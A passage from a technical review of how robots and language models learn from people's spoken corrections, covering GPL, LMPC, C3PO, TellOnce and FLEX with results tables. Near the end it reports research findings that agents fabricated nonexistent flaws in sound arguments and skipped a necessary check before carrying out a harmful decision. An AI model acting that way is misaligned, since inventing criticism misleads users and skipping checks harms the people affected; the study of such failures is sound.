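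After going through all the tasks, the researchers trained the network to reproduce the expert's actions and started another round with the improved network. This procedure is a version of DAgger, which OLAF also builds on. Six rounds on 1,700 tasks in the building used 51,000 corrections.

Copying an expert teaches the network to use corrections because the expert has information that the network lacks. The expert heads for the blue door because it learned where the triangle is when it was trained on that task. The network has only the instruction, its current view and the record of past attempts and corrections. Often the correction "Enter the blue room" is the only part of this input that predicts the expert's turn towards the blue door.

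The network condenses the record into a summary, *z*:

*z* = (1/*n*) Σ MLP(*e*(*τ*ⱼ), *e*(*c*ⱼ)), summed over the *n* past attempts.

Here *τ*ⱼ is an attempt, *c*ⱼ is the correction that followed it, and *e* turns each into an embedding. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, combines the two embeddings. Another part of the model chooses the next action using *z* together with the instruction and the current view.

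Remarks like "Move a little left" depend on where the block ended up, so it matters that each correction is paired with its attempt. But an average is the same in any order, so *z* doesn't directly record which correction is the latest. Each correction also counts for less as others arrive, and after five, the newest makes up a fifth of the summary.

### One task over five attempts

In slides about GPL, Co-Reyes and colleagues follow an agent given the instruction "Move blue triangle to green goal". The program that produces the corrections always names the first subgoal the agent missed, so we can tell from each correction how far the agent got.

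| Attempt | Subgoals completed | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | Enter the blue room |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | Enter the red room |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | Exit the blue room |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | Pick up the blue triangle |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | None |

After the first correction, the agent entered the blue room, then picked up the triangle and left without further help. But after the correction about the red room, it failed to leave the blue room, and on the next attempt it didn't pick up the triangle.

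The agent lacked only two facts, which rooms held the triangle and the goal, so an ideal learner would have finished after two corrections. The other two corrections were for steps the agent had already completed once.

### Results on new tasks

For the building, Co-Reyes and colleagues report the average share of the five subgoals that the agent completed. For block pushing, the score is the share of the initial distance to the target that the agent closed. The columns show the number of corrections on the current task.

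| Test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0.066 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Building, unseen objects | 0.073 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Building, latest correction only | 0.067 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Block pushing | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A score of 0.82 means the agent completed about four of the five subgoals on average, and the share of tasks it finished completely could be lower. An ideal learner that never searched on its own would score 0.6 after one correction and 1.0 after two. Block pushing starts much higher because the instruction already gives the rough area.

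The content of the corrections, and not just the extra attempts, improved the score in the building. When the program gave only yes-or-no information, such as "you are in the wrong room", the score was still 0.09 after five corrections. When it gave compass directions to the next room instead, the score reached 0.56.

In block pushing, the words may matter less. A version of GPL that received a numerical score instead of a sentence did poorly in the building but reasonably well with the blocks.

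The researchers also trained a network that received all five subgoals at the start. It scored 0.73 in the building. GPL matched that score with three corrections and beat it with four, though it had several attempts at each task. The researchers suggest that a correction supplies only the information the agent needs at that point, and that a network may generalize better from single corrections than from a long list.

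Reinforcement learning on each new task needed more than 1,000 attempts to reach a similar level, although its final scores were higher. GPL needed five attempts, but only after the researchers had trained experts for all the practice tasks. That training is worthwhile only if the robot will face many new tasks of the same kind.

For the test with unseen objects, the researchers left certain combinations of colour and shape out of training. For example, the agent might have seen green balls and blue triangles, but never a green triangle. With five corrections, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.57 for the network that received every subgoal at the start. So the ability to use corrections extends to new combinations of familiar features, but the test included no new colours, shapes or words.

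### Why the agent needs its earlier corrections

Giving the network only the latest correction lowered its score after five corrections from 0.82 to 0.63. It even scored lower after the second correction than after the first. Co-Reyes and colleagues observed that the agent forgot what it had done before and undid its progress. For example, an agent given only "Enter the red room" may go there without the triangle.

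Keeping every correction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as the blue triangle example shows. In another failure, the agent fetched a green ball from the purple room, was then corrected to go to the green goal, and did not bring the ball on its next attempt.

Leaving out the instruction or the past attempts lowered the final score less, to 0.79 and 0.77 respectively. The corrections repeat most of what the instruction contains, and a correction like "Enter the blue room" makes sense without knowing where the agent went last time. "Move a little left" depends more on the previous attempt, but the researchers didn't run this comparison with the blocks.

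### The ability transfers but the lesson does not

Within one task, GPL's corrections persist. "Enter the blue room" still helps several attempts later because it stays in the record. When the next task begins, however, the software replaces the record with an empty one, and the network's weights are the same as before. The agent then acts according to

*π*(*a* | *s*, *L*, ∅, ∅),

where *s* is its current view, *L* is the instruction, and the empty sets stand for past attempts and corrections. Nothing in this expression depends on earlier tasks. If someone gave the agent the blue triangle task again the next day, it would be no better prepared than on its first attempt. Co-Reyes and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the design.

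GPL therefore transfers the ability to use corrections but not what they taught, in this case that the triangle is in the blue room. Zha and colleagues measured the average number of corrections per task for DROC, but that average could hide this difference because a system that learns quickly but remembers nothing between tasks can also have a low average. A better check is whether later tasks need fewer corrections than earlier ones. For GPL, the number should stay level if the tasks are equally hard.

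GPL placed the objects and goals at random for each task, so an agent that remembered "Enter the blue room" from an earlier task would usually have gone to the wrong place. Forgetting corrections between tasks was therefore the right policy, and the experiment couldn't have shown any benefit from remembering them. Remembering could help in a home, where the scissors are usually in the same drawer as the day before and the robot's physical limits, such as having only one arm, stay the same.

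Starting each task with an empty record also prevents corrections from carrying over where they aren't wanted. But what the network learned in training affects every task. In the building, training corrections that mentioned entering a room always named one that the agent should enter. If a person said, "Don't go into the blue room", the network might well go in, and clearing the record would not fix that.

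### Adding a memory to a fast learner

Like the systems that inspired it, GPL has a short memory. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a network that learns new tasks from rewards by updating its internal activity while its weights stay fixed. The activity carries over between attempts at one task, but the software resets it for the next task.

In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) added a long-term store to a network of this kind. At the end of each task, the software saves the network's internal state with a cue that identifies the task. When a similar cue appears later, the software retrieves the state saved with the closest matching cue and adds it to the network's current state.

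In one experiment, the agent chose among ten levers, one of which paid out far more often than the others. A handwritten character indicated the best lever, but the agent had to learn by trial and error which character went with which lever. Each character came back several times in different handwriting. The agent had to search again every time if it lacked the store, but with the store it lost less on each return, even though its weights were fixed.

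When a character was new, the closest match in the store came from a different character, but this seems to have done little harm. On these first encounters, the agent did about as well as standard methods without the store. This may be because a learned gate controls how much of a retrieved state enters the network. The result is encouraging evidence against unwanted carryover, but the agent learned from rewards on a very simple task, without language or a robot.

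### Limits of the experiments

GPL's results come entirely from simulation, and a program generated the corrections from a small grammar. Co-Reyes and colleagues call these corrections "fake language". The program had access to the solution and always gave the next useful step, whereas a person may skip a step, mention two at once or be wrong.

The test tasks also came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In the building, 3,240 lists of five subgoals are possible, and the researchers trained the agent on 1,700 of them. Each test task used a new list of familiar subgoals. The results therefore don't show whether the agent could use corrections for a different kind of task, such as opening a drawer.

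GPL is hard to extend to real robots because it needs an expert policy for every training task. Its agent could also start each attempt afresh, while a robot in a kitchen usually has to continue from wherever its mistake has left it. *RoboThink* (2026) reports that after a policy had begun the wrong task, it completed the corrected one in only 7% of episodes, compared with 91% when the robot first retraced its movements.

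### What pretrained language models changed

Later systems could get much of GPL's ability from models already trained on large collections of text and images. GPT-4 can interpret "You should open the drawer first" without being trained on thousands of corrected attempts, so Zha and colleagues could build DROC without training it.

In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, the network that DROC later used to match images and words. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained a second network to turn a correction into a cost map for the robot's motion planner. One correction fixed 81% of the planner's failures, and a second raised this to 93%. The system also handled objects and sentences that were not in its training data.

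Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, needed only 10 to 20 demonstrations for tasks such as putting a book on a shelf, partly because the person kept steering with a joystick. Their system used GPT-3 to determine whether a remark depended on the objects in the scene. "Tilt down a little bit" doesn't, so the same movement suits many tasks. Cui and colleagues describe this as transfer across tasks, but only the meaning of the words transfers. The software uses only the latest remark, and the person presses a button to discard it once the robot has dealt with it.

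Sharma and colleagues' system drops a correction that sets an intermediate goal once the robot reaches that goal, but it keeps corrections that set constraints, such as staying away from an object. They describe these constraints as permanent, yet their published procedure starts each task with an empty list of constraints.

Language models can also get better at using corrections. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that training on mathematics dialogues also helped with programming and language puzzles. They leave open how a model could turn what it learns in a conversation into lasting knowledge.

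## Training on whole teaching sessions: Language Model Predictive Control

GPL keeps nothing from the corrections it receives after training. Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC), which Liang and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, is meant to learn from such corrections. People teach robots by typing in a chat window, and the researchers then fine-tune the robots' language model on the saved chats. They describe the plan as fast learning from context by day and slow learning in the weights by night.

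Language Model Predictive Control is meant to improve teachability, the paper's term for the average number of messages a person has to type before the robot succeeds. The opening instruction counts as a message, so a score of 1 means the robot needed no corrections.

### From a message to a movement

The language model is PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. It writes short programs that set targets for the robot, such as keeping a robot dog's body 0.3 metres above the floor. A planner then uses a physics simulator to find movements that meet those targets. If the person types "Stand a bit taller", the model rewrites the program with a height of 0.4 metres, and the person watches the new result.

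A saved session has the form

[*P*, *h*₀, *c*₀, *h*₁, *c*₁, …, *h*_T, *c*_T, *r*],

where *P* is a prompt describing the robot and its commands, each *h* is something the person typed, each *c* is the program the model wrote in reply, and *r* records whether the person marked the session as a success.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of the model on these sessions. LMPC-Skip learns to predict the final program, *c*_T, directly from the conversation so far. LMPC-Rollouts learns to predict the rest of the conversation, including the person's next remarks, the programs that still need fixing, and the final program.

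### Choosing among predicted sessions

Each time the person types something, Rollouts samples eight possible continuations of the session. Every session in its training data ended in success, so the software treats a continuation that reaches an ending as a predicted success. If continuation *i* contains *T*ᵢ more programs, the software picks

*i** = argmin *T*ᵢ, over the continuations that reach an ending,

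and the robot runs only the first program in it. If no continuation ends within the length limit, the software picks one at random.

In this invented example, a robot dog learning to give a high-five lifts its paw too low. The person types "Higher", and the model produces these eight continuations.

| Continuations | First program | What the model predicts next | Programs until success |
|---|---|---|---|
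| 1 and 2 | Raise the paw 5 cm more | "Higher still", then "A bit more" | 3 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Raise the paw 15 cm more | "Now lean back" | 2 |
| 6 | Raise the paw 15 cm more and lean back | The person is satisfied | 1 |
| 7 and 8 | Raise the paw 5 cm more | No ending within the length limit | – |

The software picks continuation 6, even though more of the samples start differently. If the dog then topples and the person types "You're falling over", the software discards all the predictions and samples eight new ones that account for the remark. Model predictive control is the engineering term for planning several steps ahead, taking one step and planning again.

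This rule favours optimistic predictions, since it takes the shortest of eight samples from a model trained only on successes. Adding failed sessions to the training data would let the model predict failure too, but when Liang and colleagues tried this, success on unseen tasks fell by 14 points. They suspect that too many of the eight samples then predicted failure.

### Thirty-five teachers and 78 tasks

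The 35 teachers were not engineers or researchers and didn't know the robot code. They taught five types of simulated robot: the dog, an arm on a mobile base, Aloha (a pair of arms with grippers), a pair of Kuka industrial arms without hands, and a Kuka arm with a three-fingered hand. In each session, a person taught the robot one task with up to seven rounds of feedback and decided whether it had succeeded.

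The researchers used 51 of the 78 tasks for training and held out the other 27. The first round of teaching produced 299 successful sessions for fine-tuning, and a larger version of PaLM 2 wrote five paraphrases of each human message to add variety. In the evaluation, software assigned tasks and models at random, and the teachers didn't know which model they were talking to. Practice is unlikely to explain the results, because their success with the original model hardly changed between the first and second halves of the experiments.

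The comparison also included a system that retrieved past examples without fine-tuning. It searched earlier sessions with the same type of robot for opening instructions similar to the new one, chose five varied examples from the closest matches, and put their instructions and final programs in the model's context. The table gives the results on the held-out tasks.

| Model | Success | Success without corrections | Success after corrections | Tasks solved at least once | Messages per successful session |
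|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 81.5% | 2.4 |
| PaLM 2 with retrieval | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 75.0% | 2.0 |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 88.9% | 1.6 |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 88.9% | 1.9 |

Rollouts clearly improved on the original model. The differences from retrieval are less certain because the median was only four sessions per model and task. The 7.5-point gap between retrieval and Skip could easily be due to chance, but the 14.4-point gap between retrieval and Rollouts is less likely to be.

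Many of the held-out tasks were also close relatives of the training tasks. The dog's training tasks included a high-five with the right paw, walking to the left and closing the middle drawer. Its held-out tasks included a high-five with the left paw, walking to the right and closing the bottom drawer. This is still transfer by the definition used here, but a smaller step than DROC's transfer from fetching milk to slicing a carrot.

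A separate experiment tested whether the training transferred to new robots. Liang and colleagues trained the models on sessions with the dog, the mobile arm and Aloha, then had people teach the two Kuka robots, which use different commands. The success rate for Rollouts was 31.5 points higher than for the original model, and the rate for Skip was 18.6 points higher. A memorised program for the dog would be useless on a Kuka arm, so the models must have learned something more general about writing or revising programs.

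The researchers also tried Rollouts on a real robot dog and mobile arm, after training it only on simulated sessions. Average success over eight tasks was 75%, compared with 53.8% for the original model. The entire gain came from three tasks, each with four or five sessions per model. The two models tied on the other five tasks.

### Better at being taught

The success rates combine two abilities, writing a good program straight away and fixing a bad one after a correction. Dividing the successes after corrections by the share of sessions that needed any gives a rough measure of the second ability:

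- PaLM 2: 21.9 / 82.5 = 27%
- Retrieval: 24.0 / 72.1 = 33%
- Skip: 17.8 / 58.3 = 31%
- Rollouts: 31.5 / 65.2 = 48%

With Rollouts, people rescued nearly half of the sessions that started badly, compared with about a third or fewer with the other models. The comparison is slightly unfair to Skip, because it solved more tasks at the first attempt and its remaining tasks were probably harder. But Rollouts also responded best according to the teachers, who marked 26.5% of its later replies as good, compared with 24.7% for Skip, 20.9% for retrieval and 18.1% for the original model.

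Retrieval seems to have helped the model write valid code, but not respond to feedback. Liang and colleagues had a language model classify what went wrong in the sessions. Retrieval cut the share with invalid code from 17.4% to 6.4%, as one would expect when the model has five working programs to copy from. The share in which the code didn't respond to the person's feedback was 19.8% with retrieval, slightly higher than the original model's 16.8%, and 11.3% with Rollouts.

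LMPC's gains also don't seem to come mainly from memorising particular lessons. Skip improved by about the same amount on trained and held-out tasks (21 and 20 points), and Rollouts improved less on the trained ones (17 points against 27), whereas memorisation should have helped most on the trained tasks. This is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't balance the two sets of tasks, which may differ in difficulty.

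There is some evidence that corrections persist. On trained tasks, the original model succeeded without any correction in 13.0% of sessions, and Skip did so in 34.6%. Those sessions began with an empty conversation, so the improvement had to come from the weights. But, as with OLAF, it came from a whole batch of teaching, about six sessions per training task, and not from any one person's remark.

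The plan of teaching by day and training by night also depends on gains building up over repeated rounds, and so far they haven't. When Liang and colleagues collected new sessions with the fine-tuned models and trained again, success on held-out tasks fell by 1.9 points for Rollouts and 4.7 for Skip. These drops are small enough to be noise, but there was no sign of further improvement. The models' scores on a separate robot programming test stayed within two points of the original 51%, so the training did little damage elsewhere.

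### Imitating the best teachers

Part of LMPC's success depends on whose sessions the model imitates. Liang and colleagues scored each teacher's success on the training tasks, weighting each task *n* by its difficulty,

*d*(*n*) = 1 − (average success rate on task *n*).

A teacher who always succeeds at a task with an average success rate of 20% therefore earns 0.8, while one who always succeeds at a task with an average rate of 90% earns 0.1. The researchers replaced the usernames of the top quarter of teachers with the label "top-user" in the training data. Afterwards, the software labeled everyone who used the fine-tuned model as a top user.

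The label had a large effect, although the researchers measured it only on the dog and the mobile arm. Without it, success on held-out tasks was 10.5 points lower for Rollouts and 26.1 points lower for Skip. Training only on top users' data also lowered success, by 21.7 points for Rollouts and 13.6 for Skip, probably because those users had taught only 11 of the training tasks. The model seems to need many people's sessions to cover the tasks, and the label to make it follow the top users' style.

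It is less clear what the best teachers did differently. They tended to start with simple instructions and add detail if the robot got something wrong. GPT-4 also rated their messages as kinder and less often numerical than other people's, but Liang and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

Labeling everyone "top-user" helps the average user but removes information about personal preferences. Liang and colleagues note that "move a bit to the left" may call for different movements depending on who says it, and their first reason for adding usernames was to let the model learn such differences. If the best teachers liked the dog to stand tall, the model might make it stand tall for everyone. The experiments didn't test whether this happens.

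### A weak opponent for fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats retrieval for unseen tasks, but the retrieval system they tested is much simpler than DROC, which they mention as the most closely related work. DROC distils corrections into rules, whereas their retrieval system kept no corrections, so the model was given examples of good programs but not what people had objected to. The system is closer to the saved plans that Zha and colleagues used as a baseline, which DROC outperformed.

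The top-user label also complicates the comparison, because the paper describes nothing similar for retrieval. If removing the label lowered success by as much on all five robots as it did on two, Rollouts would score about 56% and Skip about 33%, compared with 52% for retrieval. Retrieval might also have scored higher if it had used only the best teachers' programs, so the advantage of fine-tuning itself could be quite small.

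Liang and colleagues take the lower share of tasks that retrieval solved at least once as a sign that it struggles with novel tasks, but the reported 75.0% can't be a share of 27 tasks, because 20 tasks would be 74.1% and 21 would be 77.8%. The paper also reports that retrieval did better than the original model on 44% of held-out tasks, the same on 25% and worse on 31%, which fits 16 tasks. The appendix lists exactly 16 held-out tasks for the dog, the mobile arm and Aloha combined.

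Retrieval was therefore probably tested only on those three robots. That would make sense if the store had no usable sessions for the Kuka robots, since the system retrieved examples only from the same type of robot. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about whether the main training data included the pair of Kuka arms.) The 81.5% for the original model fits 22 of 27 tasks, so the two figures seem to describe different sets of tasks. The overall success rates may also describe different sets of tasks.

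### Do weights generalize by rule?

Liang and colleagues attribute the advantage of fine-tuning to how language models generalize, which is by similarity from their context and by rule from training. On this account, a model with five drawer programs in its context would do well with another drawer but badly with a door, while a model trained on those programs could have learned something that applies to both.

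*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested this difference directly. Suppose a red circle and a red square are both called "dax", and a blue square is called "wug". Colour alone explains the names, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule will call a blue circle "wug". A learner that goes by overall similarity will be undecided, because the blue circle has the shape of one dax and the colour of the wug.

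Small networks that the researchers trained from scratch on artificial data behaved as Liang and colleagues describe. They followed the rule completely when the examples were in their training data, and relied on similarity when the examples were in their context. But a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, partly followed the rule even when the examples were in its context. Smaller language models did so less, and one with a billion parameters relied almost entirely on similarity. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to do this from language, which is full of rules.

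PaLM 2 is also a language model trained on text, so the results for small networks are a poor guide to it. Chan and colleagues didn't test how the large models generalize from their weights, because that would have required retraining them. Their experiments therefore support Liang and colleagues' contrast only for networks very different from the one in LMPC.

Later experiments with language models found something close to the opposite. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same made-up facts either in its context or as training data. One fact was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The model usually did better on such reversals, and on simple logical deductions, when the facts were in its context.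 When it had to name fictional celebrities from their descriptions, it was almost always right with the facts in context and almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning.

This suggests that a robot's model trained on "The robot can't open a drawer while holding the scissors" might fail to conclude that it should put down a plate before opening a cupboard, even though it could work this out if the sentence were in its context. *Latent learning* (2025) makes the related argument that retrieving an experience from memory lets a model use it for purposes that didn't matter when the model learned it.

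However, Lampinen and colleagues put all or much of the training material in the context at once, which is closer to ARCHITECT's approach than to retrieving five programs. Their main tests also involved facts, whereas LMPC learns a way of responding to people. In a preliminary test with an invented mathematical procedure, putting the material in context still worked better, especially with few examples.

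They also improved fine-tuning by having the model write out what follows from the facts while it has them in context, then training on those conclusions too. This often matched or beat leaving the facts in context. LMPC's paraphrases are a weak version of this idea, since they reword what people typed without drawing conclusions from it. Even so, leaving out the paraphrases lowered Rollouts' success on held-out tasks by 7 points. A stronger version for robots might work out what each correction implies for other objects and tasks, and add those implications to the training data. The risk is that the model would learn wrong implications too.

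Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute the conflicting results on how the two methods compare partly to unequal comparisons. They gave 18 open models the same strings from artificial languages, either in context or as training data, and tested whether the models could tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually did better when the test strings came from the language the model had learned. When they came from a different language, the two methods did equally well, but both worked only if that language was close to the original.

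If the same holds for robots, fine-tuning should work best on tasks very similar to the trained ones, such as a high-five with the other paw. That fits LMPC's main results without assuming that the models learned rules. It explains the gains on the Kuka robots less well, although the models may have been applying a familiar skill, revising a program after feedback, to unfamiliar commands.

A single correction may be the hardest case for learning from context. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), people and OpenAI's o1-mini saw example numbers and judged which others belonged to the same set. With several examples, the model used both similarity and rules. With only one, it favored numbers close to that example, while people also considered rules such as "multiples of 5". A robot's model that behaved the same way would apply a single correction too narrowly,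 but one older model's behavior in a number game is weak evidence that robots' models would do this.

### What newer experiments add

PaLM 2 is now an old model, and newer ones would start from a higher baseline than its 39.4%. They can already do some of what fine-tuning taught it, such as writing code that runs, but they may still need training to respond to corrections. Klissarov and colleagues found that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models failed to solve many hard mathematics and programming problems after several rounds of feedback.

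Their training method resembles Rollouts. A copy of the model acts as a teacher with access to the answer, and the student learns from whole conversations in which it has to use the teacher's hints. For Gemma 3, a small Google model, training on single answers improved the first attempt just as much, but only training on conversations gave an advantage that kept growing with more feedback. Skip and Rollouts differed in much the same way. These two different experiments suggest that a model gets better at using corrections if its training includes the corrections and not just the final answers.

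*MEM* (2026) has a similar result for robot movements, though its corrections were demonstrations rather than language. After a VLA failed, a person stepped in and demonstrated a better way, such as grasping a chopstick at a different height. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the VLA on these demonstrations. The version with a short-term memory, which contained the failed attempt during training, learned to change its approach after a mistake. The version without one made much less use of the same corrections, because it had no record of what it had just tried.

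No newer experiment appears to compare retrieval with fine-tuning on people's verbal corrections to robots. The user study in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* switched live corrections and the stored skill library on and off across six conditions, but none involved fine-tuning the model. A fair comparison would give the same saved sessions to a system that distils them into rules, one that retrieves whole conversations and one that fine-tunes on them, with the same language model and held-out tasks. It would also need to bring back the original teachers to see whether each still had to make the same correction.

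## Keeping feedback where it belongs: C3PO and FLEX

None of the experiments on MEMO, ARCHITECT, OLAF or Language Model Predictive Control included a situation where the robot should have ignored a correction. The clearest early measurement of how often models apply feedback where they shouldn't comes from text models. For *RLVF*, Stephan and colleagues assembled 100 pieces of feedback on how a language model should answer, half written by themselves and half by GPT-4. Each piece, such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to a boss, applied only in some contexts.

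They tested the feedback on prompts where it applied, on unrelated prompts, and on "near-scope" prompts that only resemble the relevant ones, such as the question about Python and Julia.

### Following feedback and overdoing it

Stephan and colleagues compared each answer with the unmodified model's answer to the same prompt and scored how much better it followed the feedback, from −1 to 1. They used simple rules to score answers for 14 pieces of feedback, on matters such as length, and GPT-4 for the rest. The average score on relevant prompts is *F*, for following. On the other prompts any change is unwanted, so they averaged the size of the score, ignoring its sign, to get *S*, for spillover. The overall score is (*F* + 1 − *S*)/2, so a model that ignores all feedback gets 0.5.

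| Method | Following (*F*) | Spillover (*S*) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers and on unchanged answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| Preference training alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
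| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

Spillover was high even when the prompt included an instruction to use the feedback only where it was relevant. Having the model reason about relevance first halved the spillover, but reduced how well it followed the feedback where it did apply by almost as much. Preference training alone did worse than ignoring the feedback altogether.

### How C3PO holds other behaviour fixed

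C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization) needs only one sentence of feedback from a person. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback might apply, then writes relevant and near-scope prompts for each category. The unrelated prompts come from a public dataset. Mistral-7B, the small model being corrected, answers all the prompts as it normally would, then revises its answers to the relevant ones to follow the feedback.

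Training then minimises a sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*(preference, relevant prompts) + *λ*₁ *L*(imitation, unrelated prompts) + *λ*₂ *L*(imitation, near-scope prompts).

The preference loss trains the model to favour the revised answer over the original. If training has made the revised answer *u* times as likely as it was at the start, and the original answer *v* times as likely, the loss is −log(*u*/(*u* + *v*)). It starts at 0.69, when *u* and *v* are both 1, and falls to 0.22 if the revised answer becomes twice as likely and the original half as likely. The two imitation losses train the model to keep giving its old answers where the feedback doesn't apply, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the weights of these losses. Each piece of feedback came with 960 near-scope and 960 unrelated prompts.

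Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO cut spillover from 0.503 to 0.150 and lowered following from 0.677 to 0.563. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the feedback applies. If a share *p* of all prompts is relevant, the net benefit over ignoring the feedback is

*p* × *F* − (1 − *p*) × *S*,

which is positive when *p* is greater than *S*/(*F* + *S*). For feedback in the prompt, that means at least 43% of prompts have to be relevant, and for C3PO at least 21%. This treats a wrong application as exactly as bad as a right one is good. It is also somewhat harsh on both methods, since everyday prompts would include fewer near misses than the test did. But most corrections to a household robot concern far less than a fifth of what it does, so even C3PO's spillover might be too much.

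GPT-4 also determined where each piece of feedback applied. The test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, so the results show that the model learned the boundary GPT-4 set. They don't show whether the speaker would have set the same one.

Holding behaviour fixed too rigidly also does harm. In one variant, the researchers trained the model to match its old probabilities for every possible next word on the irrelevant prompts, instead of just imitating its old answers. The model then followed the feedback much less on prompts where the feedback applied.

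C3PO puts the change from each piece of feedback in its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the original ones. In a test on ten pairs of feedback, adding the two adapters together worked almost as well as using each alone. If this held for larger numbers of adapters, developers could remove a correction by leaving out its adapter, which is not possible with OLAF's retrained policy.

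None of this is evidence about robots. Mistral-7B is also an old and small model, and newer models may be better at applying a remark only when it is relevant.

### Where newer agents stand

Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs, are a closer comparison because they act on what they remember. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that these agents often fail to apply a correction at all. They started with 142 cases from one person's work in which a coding agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction, and turned some of them into 19 new tasks with 29 checks. One check was whether the agent deleted its debugging files before it stopped.

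Across six models, the agents passed 31.6% of the checks with no memory and 42.5% with Mem0, a system that retrieves past records. Giving them only the relevant rules raised this to 54.0%, so they still failed nearly half of the checks with the right rule in the context. The pass rate reached 70.1% when each rule came with explicit conditions and software checked the agent's work against it.

Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce on this result. It stores each correction with its conditions and exceptions. If a person who likes concise answers says "be detailed this time", the stored preference doesn't change, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. Before TellOnce activates an automatic check, it tests the check on invented cases, including at least one where the rule doesn't apply.

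On one benchmark with simulated users, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke a preference in 81.5% of rounds when it used the best competing memory system. The rate was 55.5% when it received TellOnce's relevant rules as plain text, and 39.2% when the checks were added. These rates count preferences that the agent should have followed and didn't. An agent that applied every rule everywhere could score well, so they are weak evidence about unwanted carryover.

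*The Memory Trap* provides better evidence of carryover in recent models. Besides permissions, Liang and colleagues tested feedback about criticism. A user described a setback, such as a failed exam, that happened because earlier feedback had let errors through, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. The agents wrote notes about this and later judged 40 sound arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find nonexistent flaws in 60.5% of them with the notes, compared with about 1% without.

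TellOnce writes conditions into a rule, which keeps the rule from being too broad. But the permission experiments showed that agents can also apply a person's exact words too widely. In one set of tasks, the agent had to carry out a batch of reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary check in about 83% of episodes whether it had its own note or the full original conversation, so an accurate record did not help in these tasks.

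### Editing what a robot's reward depends on

FLEX, the system presented in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, applies the problem to robots. It keeps a correction as a change to the robot's reward function, which gives every possible path a score:

*R*(*τ*) = Σ *θ*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*τ*).

Here *τ* is a path, each *φ*ᵢ is a feature, such as how far the gripper stays from a laptop, and *θ*ᵢ is its weight. The robot takes the path with the highest score. FLEX learns the weights from demonstrations and uses language only to decide which features to include. A feature that is left out can't affect the path, however many demonstrations the robot gets.

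After each remark, GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, carries out three operations in this order:

- ADD: if the present features don't cover the remark, write code for a new one.
- GENERALIZE: work out the intent behind the remark, and replace a feature that is too specific with one for a broader property.
- MASK: remove any feature that doesn't matter for the task.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and its owner says, "Don't spill on my laptop." ADD creates a feature for distance to the laptop, and the robot starts going around the laptop. Later, someone leaves a phone against the laptop. The path around the laptop also avoids the phone, so the owner has nothing to correct. Then someone takes the laptop away. The laptop feature is now zero for every path, and the robot may carry the coffee straight over the phone.

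The owner says, "Don't spill on my phone too." A system that can only add features will create a second one for phones, then another for a calculator. GENERALIZE replaces the laptop feature with distance to electronic devices, which covers the calculator before anyone mentions it. A test with the laptop and phone together would not have shown that the first rule was too narrow, because the robot would have behaved correctly.

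The full sequence also includes a mistaken instruction, "Go near the bowl", which the person later takes back. MASK then removes the bowl feature.

### Did FLEX generalise correctly?

The researchers first tested FLEX on a simulated nine-by-nine grid. In one version, the robot has to cross a kitchen with a stove, a kettle and a fridge, and the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The robot should sometimes apply this to the kettle too, but the fridge doesn't matter. The researchers compared FLEX with three other methods: ALGAE, which only adds features; a method that starts from a long list of features and only removes them; and a single prompt that rewrites the whole list at once. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst. The table gives four of the seven combinations of edits.

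| Edit needed | FLEX | Adding only | Removing only | Single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

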